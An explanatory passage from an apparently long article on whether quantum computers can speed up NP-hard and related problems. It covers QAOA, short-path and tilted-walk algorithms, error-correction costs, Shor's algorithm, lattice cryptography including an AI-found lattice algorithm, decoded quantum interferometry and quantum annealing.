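| Memetic tabu search (classical heuristic) | 1.34^N | 5 × 10^12 |
| QAOA with quantum minimum finding | 1.21^N | 2 × 10^8 |

On its own, QAOA is slower than memetic tabu search, which combines an evolving population of sequences with local search. It becomes faster only when combined with quantum minimum finding, a form of Grover's search that reduces the number of repetitions to about its square root. The resulting speedup over the best classical heuristic is still less than quadratic, because the classical growth factor, 1.34, is the quantum growth factor, 1.21, raised to the power of about 1.54.

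The fits could also be wrong. *Quantum Optimization Benchmarking Library* (2025) warns that exponents of this kind are notoriously hard to estimate for inputs nobody has tried yet. If the true base for QAOA with minimum finding were even slightly higher, 1.25 instead of 1.21, the algorithm would take 26 times as many steps at N = 100.

### The short-path algorithm

In 2018 the physicist Matthew Hastings proposed an algorithm that seemed to achieve more than a quadratic speedup. Adiabatic quantum algorithms slowly change a simple physical system into one whose lowest-energy state is the best solution. Hastings' short-path algorithm makes only a small part of this change. It adds a weak term that lowers the energy of good solutions, then prepares the lowest-energy state of the resulting system. The chance that measuring this state gives the best solution is still tiny, but it can be exponentially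 larger than in the equal superposition, and a Grover-style search then amplifies it.

In 2023, Alexander Dalzell and three colleagues proved running-time bounds for two families of problems. In MAX-Ek-LIN2, the input is a list of weighted equations, each stating whether the sum of k bits is odd or even, and the goal is to satisfy equations with the largest possible total weight. MAX-k-CSP allows any kind of condition on up to k variables and includes MAX-3-SAT, the task of satisfying as many 3-SAT conditions as possible. For both families, the running time has the form 2^((1−c)n/2) for some c above zero, which is less than the square root of the time exhaustive search takes.

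Le Gall and Tamaki (2026), in *Dequantizing Short-Path Quantum Algorithms*, asked how well a classical computer could do under the same assumptions. For MAX-Ek-LIN2, the main assumption is that good solutions are rare, meaning that at most 2^((1−γ)n) assignments come within a fraction η of the best score. The score is the satisfied weight minus the unsatisfied weight, so a random assignment scores zero on average.

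The classical conditioning-and-search algorithm draws random assignments until one scores well enough, then checks every assignment in its neighborhood. It repeats this until a neighborhood contains the best assignment. For n = 100, k = 3, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, there are at most 2^60 good assignments. Suppose there are exactly 2^60, so one in 2^40 random assignments is good. About 2^41 of the good ones, or one in 2^19, are close enough to the best assignment for the local search to find it. The algorithm therefore needs about 2^19 rounds, each with about 2^40 random draws and a local search of about 2^41 steps. The total is 2^19 × (2^40 + 2^41), or roughly 2^60 to 2^61.

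With the same numbers, the proven bound on the short-path algorithm's running time is about 2^49. This improves on the classical algorithm, but a quadratic speedup would reduce the time further, to about 2^30. Le Gall and Tamaki show that a quantum computer can achieve that speedup just by applying Grover-style search to their classical method.

For 3-SAT conditions, the proven gains are very small. If every variable appears equally often and all the conditions can be satisfied at once, the constant c in the short-path bound is about 0.000004. Ignoring smaller factors, the algorithm would be twice as fast as a plain Grover search only at about 480,000 variables. Le Gall and Tamaki's constant is about 0.00125, so their algorithm is twice as fast as exhaustive search from about 800 variables.

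The short-path algorithm may run faster in practice than these proofs suggest. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dalzell's team fitted a running time of about 2^(0.43n) to random problems with three variables per term, compared with 2^(0.5n) for a plain Grover search. However, the fit is to small inputs, and the classical method in the comparison is exhaustive search.

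### Tilted walks

In *Super-Quadratic Quantum Speedups for Combinatorial Optimization via Tilted Walks*, Ozgul and Chakrabarti (2026) aim for a more than quadratic speedup over conditioning-and-search. Their algorithm first uses a Grover-style search to prepare a superposition of all the good assignments. It then shifts amplitude toward the good assignments that are close to the best one, and searches their neighborhoods to find the solution.

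The middle stage repeatedly applies an operator that replaces each string's amplitude with the sum of two terms. The first is the average amplitude of the strings that differ from it in one bit. The second is the string's old amplitude multiplied by b and by its score, which is scaled to lie between 1/2 and 1. Starting from an equal superposition of all strings with b = 1, one application multiplies the amplitude of a string by 2 if its score is 1 and by 1.5 if its score is 1/2.

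The operator is divided by its largest possible growth factor so that the squares of the amplitudes don't add up to more than 1. A string therefore gains amplitude only if its amplitude would grow nearly that fast without the division. Ozgul and Chakrabarti prove that this happens if a single flip changes the score only slightly and the strings near the best solution score well above both the average and the cutoff for a good assignment. Different strings need different numbers of applications of the operator, so the algorithm uses an average over many such numbers. The contributions to this average are all positive, so they don't cancel.

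The resulting running time is 2^((1−c−κ)n/2), where 2^((1−c)n) is the time for conditioning-and-search and κ is a constant above zero. The proof covers weighted MAX-Ek-LIN2 and MAX-k-CSP, under conditions on how evenly the weights are spread. For MAX-k-CSP, it also requires the neighborhoods of the best solution to be large enough, which is always true if every constraint has the same number of variables and at least six of them.

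Ozgul and Chakrabarti do not calculate κ, and they say the provable gains of such algorithms tend to be very small. They expect larger gains with better settings of b but leave the numerical study to future work. They also acknowledge that conditioning-and-search is not the best known classical algorithm for MAX-k-CSP. Their theorem therefore shows that the quantum mechanism is more than a restatement of Le Gall and Tamaki's classical one, but not that a quantum computer has a super-quadratic advantage on these problems.

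### Which claims still hold

The compendium by Kammerlander and colleagues lists problems with good evidence of a super-quadratic speedup in actual running time, rather than in the number of black-box queries. Its entry on these exact optimization algorithms is cautious, although Chakrabarti is one of the entry's two authors. The table combines the entry with the results above.

| Problem and algorithm | Claimed quantum time | Classical comparison | Evidence | Super-quadratic today? |
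|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-Ek-LIN2 and MAX-k-CSP, short path | 2^((1−c)n/2) | Exhaustive search | Proved | No, because of Le Gall and Tamaki |
| Random problems with three variables per term, short path | 2^(0.43n) | Exhaustive search | Fitted | Not established |
| MAX-Ek-LIN2 and MAX-k-CSP, tilted walks | 2^((1−c−κ)n/2) | Conditioning-and-search | Proved, size of κ unknown | Only against that method |
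| Maximum Independent Set on regular graphs of high degree, short path | Below the square root of the classical time | Algorithms known before October 2026 | Proved | Not for very large graphs |

Maximum Independent Set asks for the largest set of points in a graph with no links between them. In a regular graph, every point has the same number of links. The compendium describes the short-path speedup for this problem on regular graphs as super-quadratic over all known algorithms, and Le Gall and Tamaki's method does not directly apply. But on large enough graphs, the subexponential classical algorithms that followed from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are faster than any quantum algorithm whose running time is a fixed base raised to the power n. The compendium's claim therefore holds only for graphs of realistic size, where the new algorithms are useless.

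Majdoddin observes that Anthropic's algorithm can also solve MAX-3-SAT in subexponential time if the number of conditions is proportional to the number of variables, because it can count how many assignments satisfy exactly j conditions, for every j. With as many conditions as variables, it becomes faster than the best earlier classical algorithms only at about 2^1016 conditions, even after Majdoddin's improvements. The subexponential result does not cover formulas with many more conditions than variables.

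The compendium also reports a super-quadratic speedup for the group relaxation of integer programs, a simplified problem that helps some solvers rule out bad solutions sooner. That speedup is relative to a search over every feasible solution, which is the best possible classical method in the most general case. However, nobody has yet found a way to generate typical hard inputs on which any quantum algorithm in this class has a super-quadratic lead over the best classical method.

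### Error correction and slow gates

All these step counts assume perfect gates. On today's machines, about one in a thousand two-qubit gates has an error, while the 80-variable Grover search described earlier would tolerate only about 2 errors in 10^16. Error correction has to close that gap. In the most studied scheme, the surface code, a grid of physical qubits stores each qubit of the computation, called a logical qubit. The machine makes joint measurements of neighboring qubits about a million times a second, which reveal errors without revealing the stored data.

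Google showed in 2024 that quantum error correction works better as the grid of qubits grows. A logical qubit made of 101 physical qubits had an error rate of 0.143% per round of measurements, and the rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the grid grew by two rows and two columns. If that factor held, reaching an error rate of 2 in 10^16 would take a grid 85 qubits wide, with over 14,000 physical qubits for each logical one. If better hardware raised the factor to 10, about 2,200 would be enough.

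Error correction also makes gates slow. Each logical gate takes many repeated measurements, and a classical computer has to interpret the results before some later gates can begin. A Grover round for 100 variables runs about 6,000 gates in sequence. If each gate takes 10 microseconds, a round takes about 60 milliseconds, and the quantum computer completes about 17 rounds a second.

In 2021 Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google worked through examples of this kind in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*. They concluded that quadratic speedups would give no advantage on early error-corrected machines, even if logical gates became more than ten times faster. Quartic speedups, which reduce T steps to about T^(1/4), looked much more practical.

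Estimates of the necessary hardware have fallen since then, though most of them are for code-breaking with Shor's algorithm. In 2019 the best estimate for breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key was 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. Craig Gidney of Google reduced that in 2025 to under a million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break the elliptic-curve keys that protect cryptocurrencies in minutes. But Gidney's method uses fewer qubits by running longer, and when an algorithm offers only a small speedup, the main problem is how long each step takes. Kammerlander and colleagues still assume in 2026 that a practical advantage will probably need more than a quadratic speedup.

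Existing machines are far smaller than any of these estimates require. Google's 2024 chip has 105 qubits, and Quantinuum's Helios, released in late 2025, has 98. Small error-corrected runs are already possible, and *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026) includes QAOA on LABS among its tests. According to the paper, LABS becomes too hard to solve exactly on classical computers at around 100 variables, each of which needs its own logical qubit.

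### When a speedup breaks even

Suppose a classical data center performs 10^14 steps a second and a quantum computer performs 1,000. The classical figure corresponds to a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second and uses 10,000 of them on each candidate. The quantum figure favors the quantum computer, since the rate given above was 17 Grover rounds a second.

If the classical algorithm needs T steps and the quantum one needs √T, they take T/10^14 and √T/10^3 seconds respectively. The times are equal when √T = 10^11, or T = 10^22, which is about the number of possible assignments of 73 binary variables. Both computers then take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years. On smaller problems, the classical computer finishes first. With a quartic speedup, the quantum algorithm needs T^(1/4) steps, so the times are equal when T^(3/4) = 10^11, or T is about 5 × 10^14. Both computers then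 take about five seconds.

In general, if the classical step count is the quantum count raised to the power d, the break-even time is (10^11)^(1/(d−1))/10^3 seconds. The table applies this formula to the algorithms in this section, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms.

| Speedup | Power d | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman, 1.70961^n against 2^n | 1.29 | 10^27 years |
| LABS, 1.21^N against 1.34^N | 1.54 | 11 billion years |
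| Quadratic | 2 | 3 years |
| Short path as fitted, 2^(0.43n) against 2^n | 2.33 | 2 days |
| Cubic | 3 | 5 minutes |
| Quartic | 4 | 5 seconds |

For a quadratic speedup, multiplying the number of quantum steps by f multiplies the break-even time by f². Montanaro's test for whether a search tree contains a solution has an extra factor of √n, which is 10 for 100 variables, so its break-even time is about 300 years instead of three. Running quantum steps f times faster divides the break-even time by f². With no extra factor, 34,000 quantum steps a second would reduce it to a day.

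The two-day figure for the short-path algorithm assumes that the classical computer tries every assignment, which good classical solvers rarely have to do. Kammerlander and colleagues cite experiments in which branch-and-bound solvers find the maximum independent set of a random network with n points in about 2^(0.03n) steps. For 1,000 points that is about a billion steps, which would take the data center around 10 microseconds, a hundredth of the time the quantum computer needs for its first step.

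## Exponential speedups for problems that are not NP-hard

Slow quantum gates matter much less when the speedup is exponential. The standard example is factoring whole numbers, because doing it quickly would break RSA encryption. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, the best published classical method needs roughly 2^112 operations, or about 160 million years on a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm needs on the order of n^3 steps for an n-bit number, or about 9 billion for this key. A quantum computer that performs 1,000 steps a second would finish in about 100 days.

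Speedups this large are rare. Kammerlander and colleagues write that starting from an important practical problem and looking for a quantum algorithm seldom works, because quantum advantages depend on very specific mathematical structure that most practical problems lack. They recommend starting from problems where quantum computers are known to help and then looking for practical uses for those problems.

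### Shor's algorithm on the number 15

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the problem of finding a period. To factor 15, choose a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are

1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, ...

When the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders repeat every four steps, so the period is 4. 7^4 therefore leaves the same remainder as 7^0, which is 1, so 7^4 − 1 is a multiple of 15. Because 4 is even, 7^4 − 1 splits into (7^2 − 1) × (7^2 + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must contain one of the prime factors of 15. The largest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. Euclid's algorithm finds such divisors quickly even for enormous numbers.

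Some choices fail, such as 14. Its powers have period 2, but 14 + 1 is a multiple of 15, so the split gives only the trivial factors 1 and 15. Of the eight numbers below 15 that share no factor with it, six work. For any odd number with at least two different prime factors, at least half of the choices work.

The hard part is finding the period, which can be hundreds of digits long for an RSA key. A quantum computer starts with an equal superposition of exponents, here 0 to 15, and computes the remainder of 7^x alongside each exponent x. Suppose it then measures the remainder and gets 4. This leaves the exponents 2, 6, 10 and 14, each with amplitude 1/2. Measuring the exponent now would give one of the four at random, which isn't enough to find the gap between them.

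The quantum Fourier transform makes that gap measurable. After the transform, the amplitude of an outcome y is a sum of complex numbers, one for each remaining exponent x. These numbers are all the same size, and each points x × y/16 of the way around a circle. For y = 1, the four numbers point 2/16, 6/16, 10/16 and 14/16 of the way around, so they are evenly spaced and cancel. For y = 4, the fractions are 8/16, 24/16, 40/16 and 56/16. Each is half a turn plus a whole number of turns, so the numbers point the same way and add up. Only four outcomes remain possible, each with probability 1/4.

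| Outcome y | y/16 | Suggested period | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | Run again |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 7^4 leaves remainder 1, correct |
| 8 | 1/2 | 2 | 7^2 leaves remainder 4, run again |
| 12 | 3/4 | 4 | 7^4 leaves remainder 1, correct |

Half of all runs therefore give the period. With larger numbers, the period rarely divides the range of exponents evenly, so the peaks are slightly blurred. To compensate, the computer uses about N^2 exponents to factor a number N, which takes only twice as many qubits as N has bits.

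Nobody has used a quantum computer to factor numbers at a useful scale. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, says that no quantum computer has factored a number larger than 15, except for 21, and that the circuit for 21 relied on already knowing that 21 is 3 × 7. He doubts that anyone will ever build a useful quantum computer.

The same trick does not work on 3-SAT. When a formula's assignments are listed in order, the satisfying ones do not generally appear at regular intervals, so the Fourier transform has no pattern to pick out.

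### Why factoring is probably not NP-complete

Factoring can be stated as the yes-or-no question of whether a number N has a prime factor no larger than k. For N = 91 and k = 10, the answer is yes, and the factor 7 proves it. For k = 5, the answer is no, which anyone can verify from the full factorization, 7 × 13, by multiplying the two numbers and confirming that both are prime and greater than 5. Classical computers can efficiently test whether a number is prime, but no published classical method efficiently finds the factors of large numbers.

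Factoring is in both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that a classical computer can check efficiently. 3-SAT does not seem to be in coNP, because nobody knows how to give a short proof for every formula that has no solution.

If factoring were NP-complete, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it has no solution. An efficient translation would turn the formula into a factoring question with the answer "no", and the prime factorization would prove that answer. "No" answers to every other problem in NP would also have short proofs, so NP and coNP would be equal. Most computer scientists doubt that they are, partly because the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to NP.

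Complexity theorists have not proved that NP and coNP differ. Such a proof would also establish P ≠ NP, because P contains the opposite of every problem in it. A program that efficiently decides a question can decide its opposite by swapping its yes and no answers. Even if NP equaled coNP, that would not imply that factoring is NP-complete.

### Short vectors in lattices

Lattice problems come closer to NP-hardness. A lattice is a regular grid of points, made up of all the whole-number combinations of a few basis vectors. For example, the vectors (13, 5) and (17, 6) generate a lattice whose shortest nonzero vector is much shorter than either of them:

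4 × (13, 5) − 3 × (17, 6) = (1, 2)

In two dimensions, an eighteenth-century method quickly finds the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice. In hundreds of dimensions, all known methods for general lattices are far too slow. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1998 that finding the exact shortest vector is NP-hard, using a randomized reduction.

Cryptography relies on an easier version of the problem, which asks for a vector at most some factor longer than the shortest. That factor grows as a power of the number of dimensions, d. In 2004 Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed that once the factor reaches about √d, both answers to the yes-or-no version have short proofs. The argument about factoring then applies, so these approximate problems are not NP-hard unless NP equals coNP.

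Most lattice encryption uses a related problem called learning with errors (LWE). The input is a long list of linear equations in secret whole numbers, such as 3s + 5t ≈ 12. Every right-hand side is slightly wrong, and all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secrets. Regev proved that an efficient method for LWE would let a quantum computer solve approximate lattice problems efficiently.

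In April 2024, Chen (2024) claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have an efficient quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. He claimed that this also gave an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain problems on all n-dimensional lattices to within a factor of about n^4.5. He withdrew both claims eight days later, after Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in one step that he could not fix.

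ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, are post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both use lattices with extra structure, which makes them faster and their keys smaller. Each vector in these lattices consists of k blocks of n numbers, where k is called the rank. If a lattice with k = 1 and n = 4 contains (a, b, c, d), it also contains (−d, a, b, c), so one vector supplies several others. ML-KEM uses n = 256 and a rank of 2, 3 or 4.

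Researchers already knew that this structure could help a quantum computer. *Mildly short vectors in cyclotomic ideal lattices in quantum polynomial time* (2021) describes a quantum algorithm for lattices of rank 1 that finds vectors within a factor of roughly 2^√n of the shortest. The best efficient methods for general lattices reach only about 2^n. Neither factor is small enough to threaten encryption.

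### Anthropic's lattice algorithm

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a much faster quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, for structured lattices. It solves some approximate shortest-vector problems and some versions of LWE on these lattices. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For any fixed rank, this is n^(O(log n)).

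Computer scientists call such a running time quasi-polynomial. It is not polynomial, because the exponent grows with n, but the exponent grows so slowly that the running time is far below exponential. The table uses 1 for the unspecified constant and base-2 logarithms, so n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)^2).

| n | n^3 | n^(log n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
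| 1,048,576 | 2^60 | 2^400 | 2^1,048,576 |

The rank makes the actual running time much longer. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Aaronson's observation that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence. If the polynomial were k^2, for example, the 2^64 in the first row would become 2^256 at rank 2 and 2^1,024 at rank 4. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank while n stays at 256. The new algorithm works best in the opposite case, where n grows and the rank stays small.

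CIRG estimates that even for the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks are also far beyond practical reach, but would need much less computation. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage over attacks that ignore the structure appears only at degrees (values of n) much larger than the 256 to 1,024 used in standardized schemes. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, estimated that the algorithms would need at least billions of error-corrected qubits, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026).

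Three companion papers strengthen the theoretical case for encryption based on unstructured lattices, which is slower but gives attackers less structure to exploit. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence if the models searched hard, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

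The main paper makes a large theoretical change, though Recht, who calls it "a total nothing result", is right that it threatens no encryption in use. Aaronson wrote that the new algorithm scales much better with n than anyone had known or expected. CIRG expects further improvements soon. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* points out that researchers have put far less work into quantum attacks on lattices than into classical ones.

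A practical version would still not solve NP-hard problems, because these approximate lattice problems are probably not NP-hard. By contrast, a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Translating a problem into 3-SAT might turn an input of length n into a formula of length n^3, but that would only multiply the exponent by 9.

### Decoded quantum interferometry

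In 2025 Stephen Jordan, Noah Shutty and colleagues published decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), a quantum algorithm for optimization, in *Nature*. Its best result is for the optimal polynomial intersection problem. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, and each nonzero value of x comes with a list of allowed results. The goal is to find a polynomial of limited degree that gives an allowed result at as many values of x as possible.

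For example, suppose p = 7, the polynomials are straight lines, and the allowed results are 0, 2 and 3 for every x. The line y = 2x + 1 gives 3, 5, 0, 2, 4 and 6 for x from 1 to 6, so it meets three of the six conditions.

Suppose there are about 1,000 conditions, each list allows about half of the possible results, and the polynomial has 100 coefficients. A classical computer can pick allowed results at 100 points and fit a polynomial through them. That polynomial will also meet about half of the other 900 conditions by chance, for a total of about 550. DQI meets about 718, and no known classical method meets that many in polynomial time.

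DQI prepares a superposition of polynomials in which those that meet more conditions tend to have larger amplitudes. It starts with the Fourier transform of that superposition, which is easier to build because it only involves combinations of up to 50 conditions. Each combination determines a string of numbers. The computer must erase its record of which conditions went into each string, because that record would prevent the strings from interfering with each other.

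To erase the record, the computer must work out the combination from the string, which is the same task as locating up to 50 errors in a message protected by an error-correcting code. The code here is a Reed–Solomon code, the type used in QR codes, and it has a fast classical decoder. A final Fourier transform and a measurement then produce a good polynomial. If the decoder can correct errors in a fraction f of the positions, the polynomial meets a fraction of about 1/2 + √(f(1 − f)) of the conditions, which is 0.718 when f = 0.05.

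The problem resembles the one Yamakawa and Zhandry solved with a random oracle, but here the allowed results are an explicit list that a classical computer can read. The speedup is therefore over the best known classical algorithms, and nobody has proved that a faster classical algorithm is impossible.

Classical methods have done better on problems with less algebraic structure. Jordan and colleagues built a large set of sparse equations on which DQI beat simulated annealing and other general-purpose methods, but reported that a classical solver tailored to those equations beat DQI. Ojas Parekh then showed that DQI offers no advantage for MaxCut, which involves dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the divide. Eric Anschuetz, David Gamarnik and Jonathan Lu gave evidence that it has no advantage on random sparse equations either, under a standard assumption about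 how many errors the decoder can correct.

These replies do not affect the polynomial problem. Kammerlander and colleagues place it in the more mature part of their compendium, which requires a way to generate specific inputs on which a quantum computer should beat the best known classical methods. DQI finds a polynomial that meets more conditions than classical methods can manage, but it does not find the best polynomial, a task that is NP-hard in closely related versions of the problem.

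### A claimed exponential speedup for NP-hard Ising models

Claims of exponential speedups on NP-hard problems often cover only a restricted family of inputs. One example is Vicky Choi's claim about quantum annealing on the independent-set problem. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so solving an NP-hard problem efficiently requires a speedup on the hard inputs too. *Analytic and Stochastic Approach to Quantum Advantages in Ground State* (Ko and Lim, 2025) claims that a quantum computer can solve two NP-hard problems about Ising models in polynomial time when the number of spins exceeds some threshold.

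An Ising model is a set of tiny magnets, or spins, that each point up or down. Some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest total energy. In 1982 Francisco Barahona proved that this is NP-hard for a grid two layers deep, and also for a flat grid in a magnetic field.

Ko and Lim make two main assumptions. The starting state must have at least a 1 in 2^n chance of yielding the solution, and the gap between the lowest energy and the next, relative to the largest energy, must not shrink faster than a fixed power of 1/n. Barahona's hard inputs satisfy both. The equal superposition gives each arrangement a chance of exactly 1 in 2^n. The energies can be whole numbers, so the gap is at least 1, while the largest energy is at most the number of terms in the model. (Small random fields can break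 ties for the lowest energy without making the gap too small.)

The claimed speedup therefore covers the hard instances, so if it were real, BQP would contain NP. But the theorem behind it can't be correct. It allows any energy function that meets the gap condition, however complicated, and such a function can have any n-qubit state as its lowest-energy state. The theorem would therefore imply that a polynomial number of simple operations, called Pauli rotations, could prepare every n-qubit state to good accuracy. Ko and Lim state a similar result as a second theorem.

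Most quantum states cannot be even roughly prepared by a circuit with a polynomial number of rotations, because there are far more states than such circuits can reach. Consider circuits of a million rotations on 50 qubits. Each rotation is one of 2^100 types, and rounding its angle to one of 2^28 values makes very little difference to the result, so there are about 2^128,000,000 circuits to count. But a state of 50 qubits has about 10^15 amplitudes, and the output of a single circuit even roughly resembles less than one in 2^(10^15) of all states. All the circuits together therefore reach only a vanishing fraction of the states. The same is true for any polynomial number of rotations once the number of qubits is large enough.

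The algorithm's method also suggests which step takes exponential time. For n spins, it draws rotations at random from 4^n types and measures how each would change the energy. For a typical rotation, that effect is only about 2^(−n/2) of the largest energy. With 100 spins, detecting it would take around 2^100 measurements, about as many steps as trying every arrangement.

### The rumors about P = NP and P = BQP

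In late November 2026, rumors spread that AI companies had secretly made a discovery that would break most encryption. Aaronson wrote on November 25 that he was "virtually certain" the companies were holding back major cryptographic results, and Basu and Sabin reported speculation that one of these results might be a proof of P = NP. According to Recht, Elon Musk endorsed another rumor, that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported on November 29 that no public evidence confirmed a practical break. By early December the rumors included a proof of P = BQP.

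Neither proof has appeared, and the two would have very different consequences:

| If true | NP-complete problems | Factoring | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Efficient on classical computers | Efficient on classical computers | Might still be needed for some problems outside NP |
| P = BQP | Still open | Efficient on classical computers | Not needed for efficient computation |
| Only factoring is in P | Still open | Efficient on classical computers | Might still be needed for other problems |

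If P equaled BQP, a classical computer could efficiently solve every yes-or-no problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently. Quantum hardware could still solve these problems faster, but only by a fixed power, as with a quadratic speedup. Whether BQP contains NP would then be the same question as whether P equals NP, which would remain open.

A proof of P = NP would show that BQP contains NP, but not that P equals BQP, because BQP may contain problems outside the polynomial hierarchy. The proof also might not produce a usable algorithm. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When* that the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently computers could solve the problems.

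In March 2026, before the rumors, the programmer George Hotz bet in his blog post *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm* (geohot, 2026) that P = BQP, meaning that some classical trick could simulate quantum computers efficiently. He argues that a computer made of rolling balls and levers belongs to the same complexity class as a silicon one, and he sees no reason for a quantum computer to be different. But both of those machines follow classical rules, under which the probabilities of reaching an outcome by different routes only add up. In a quantum computer, the amplitudes of different routes can also cancel, and his comparison does not explain how to simulate that efficiently.

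In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed a narrower discovery, that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, but says the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. That makes a practical proof of P = NP unlikely, because a fast enough algorithm for NP problems would break those standards too. Anyone can check a candidate private key, so an attacker could use the algorithm to search for the right one.

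The same reasoning does not rule out P = BQP, because NIST chose those standards to withstand quantum computers. But OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that the company had not proved P = BQP, according to 格隆汇's *OpenAI研究总监辟谣：OpenAI并未证明P=BQP* (2026). The US National Security Agency also still allows RSA and 384-bit elliptic curves during its move to post-quantum encryption, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*, and a practical proof of P = BQP would break both. One cryptographer infers from the agency's list that the real weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves, but neither company has confirmed this, and the security firm Bitsight reads the list as only an inventory of systems to check.

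## Quantum annealing and the claims made for it

Companies have promoted quantum annealing more directly than any other quantum method as a way to solve NP-hard problems. An annealer slowly changes a physical system until its lowest-energy state encodes the best solution. Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed the underlying algorithm in 2000, and the company D-Wave has sold annealing machines since 2011. *How Powerful is Adiabatic Quantum Computation?* (van Dam, Mosca and Vazirani, 2001) showed that a gate-based quantum computer can simulate an anneal with only a polynomial slowdown. A proof that annealing solves an NP-hard problem efficiently would therefore prove that BQP contains NP.

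### Writing a problem as an energy function

An energy function gives every assignment a number, and the best assignment gets the lowest number. For 3-SAT, the energy can be the number of conditions an assignment violates. In the seven-condition formula, 101 has energy 0, and the other seven assignments have energy 1 because each violates exactly one condition.

For the independent-set problem, Dickson and Amin (2010), in *Does Adiabatic Quantum Optimization Fail for NP-complete Problems?*, use an energy function that subtracts 1 for every chosen point and adds a penalty above 1 for every link between two chosen points. Take three points in a row, with the middle one linked to both ends, and a penalty of 2:

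| Chosen points | Energy |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One end | −1 |
| Middle | −1 |
| Middle and one end | −2 + 2 = 0 |
| Both ends | −2 |
| All three | −3 + 4 = 1 |

The best choice is both ends. The middle point alone is a local minimum, because dropping it or adding an end raises the energy to 0. A search that only moves downhill gets stuck there. Simulated annealing, the classical method that gave quantum annealing its name, escapes by randomly accepting some uphill moves, and fewer of them as the search goes on.

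A quantum annealer starts with a different energy function, whose lowest-energy state is the equal superposition of all assignments. D-Wave's chips create this function with a magnetic field that favors an equal mixture of 0 and 1 in every qubit. The machine then gradually replaces the starting function with the problem's function. When a fraction s of the change is complete, the total energy function is (1 − s) times the starting function plus s times the problem's function. At s = 1, only the problem's function remains, and measuring the qubits gives an assignment.

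### Why small gaps make an anneal slow

According to the adiabatic theorem, a system in its lowest-energy state stays close to that state if the energy function changes slowly enough. The required time depends on the spectral gap, the energy difference between the lowest state and the next one. Changing the function too fast where the gap is small pushes the system into the higher state, and the final measurement gives a wrong answer.

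The time needed is roughly 1/g², where g is the smallest gap. If the energies change by about one unit over the whole anneal, the two lowest levels stay within about g of each other only while s moves by about g. The amplitudes of two states shift relative to each other at a rate set by their energy difference, so the system takes about 1/g to respond to a change. The safe speed near the smallest gap is therefore g divided by 1/g, or g², and the whole anneal takes 1/g² at that speed.

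This is a rule of thumb. *Unstructured Adiabatic Quantum Optimization* (Braida, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) quotes a rigorous version with further terms, one of which includes the third power of the gap. Under both versions, an anneal on n qubits is efficient if the gap shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n, but the guaranteed running time is exponential if the gap shrinks exponentially.

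### Unstructured search as an anneal

The seven-condition formula happens to be an unstructured search, since one of its eight assignments has energy 0 and the rest have energy 1. For N assignments of this kind, and a starting function that treats every state other than the equal superposition alike, van Dam and colleagues give the gap as

g(s) = √(1 − 4(1 − 1/N)s(1 − s))

With N = 8, the gap starts at 1, falls to 1/√8 (about 0.354) at the halfway point, and returns to 1. With n variables, the smallest gap is 2^(−n/2), so an anneal at constant speed takes about 2^n time, no better than trying every assignment.

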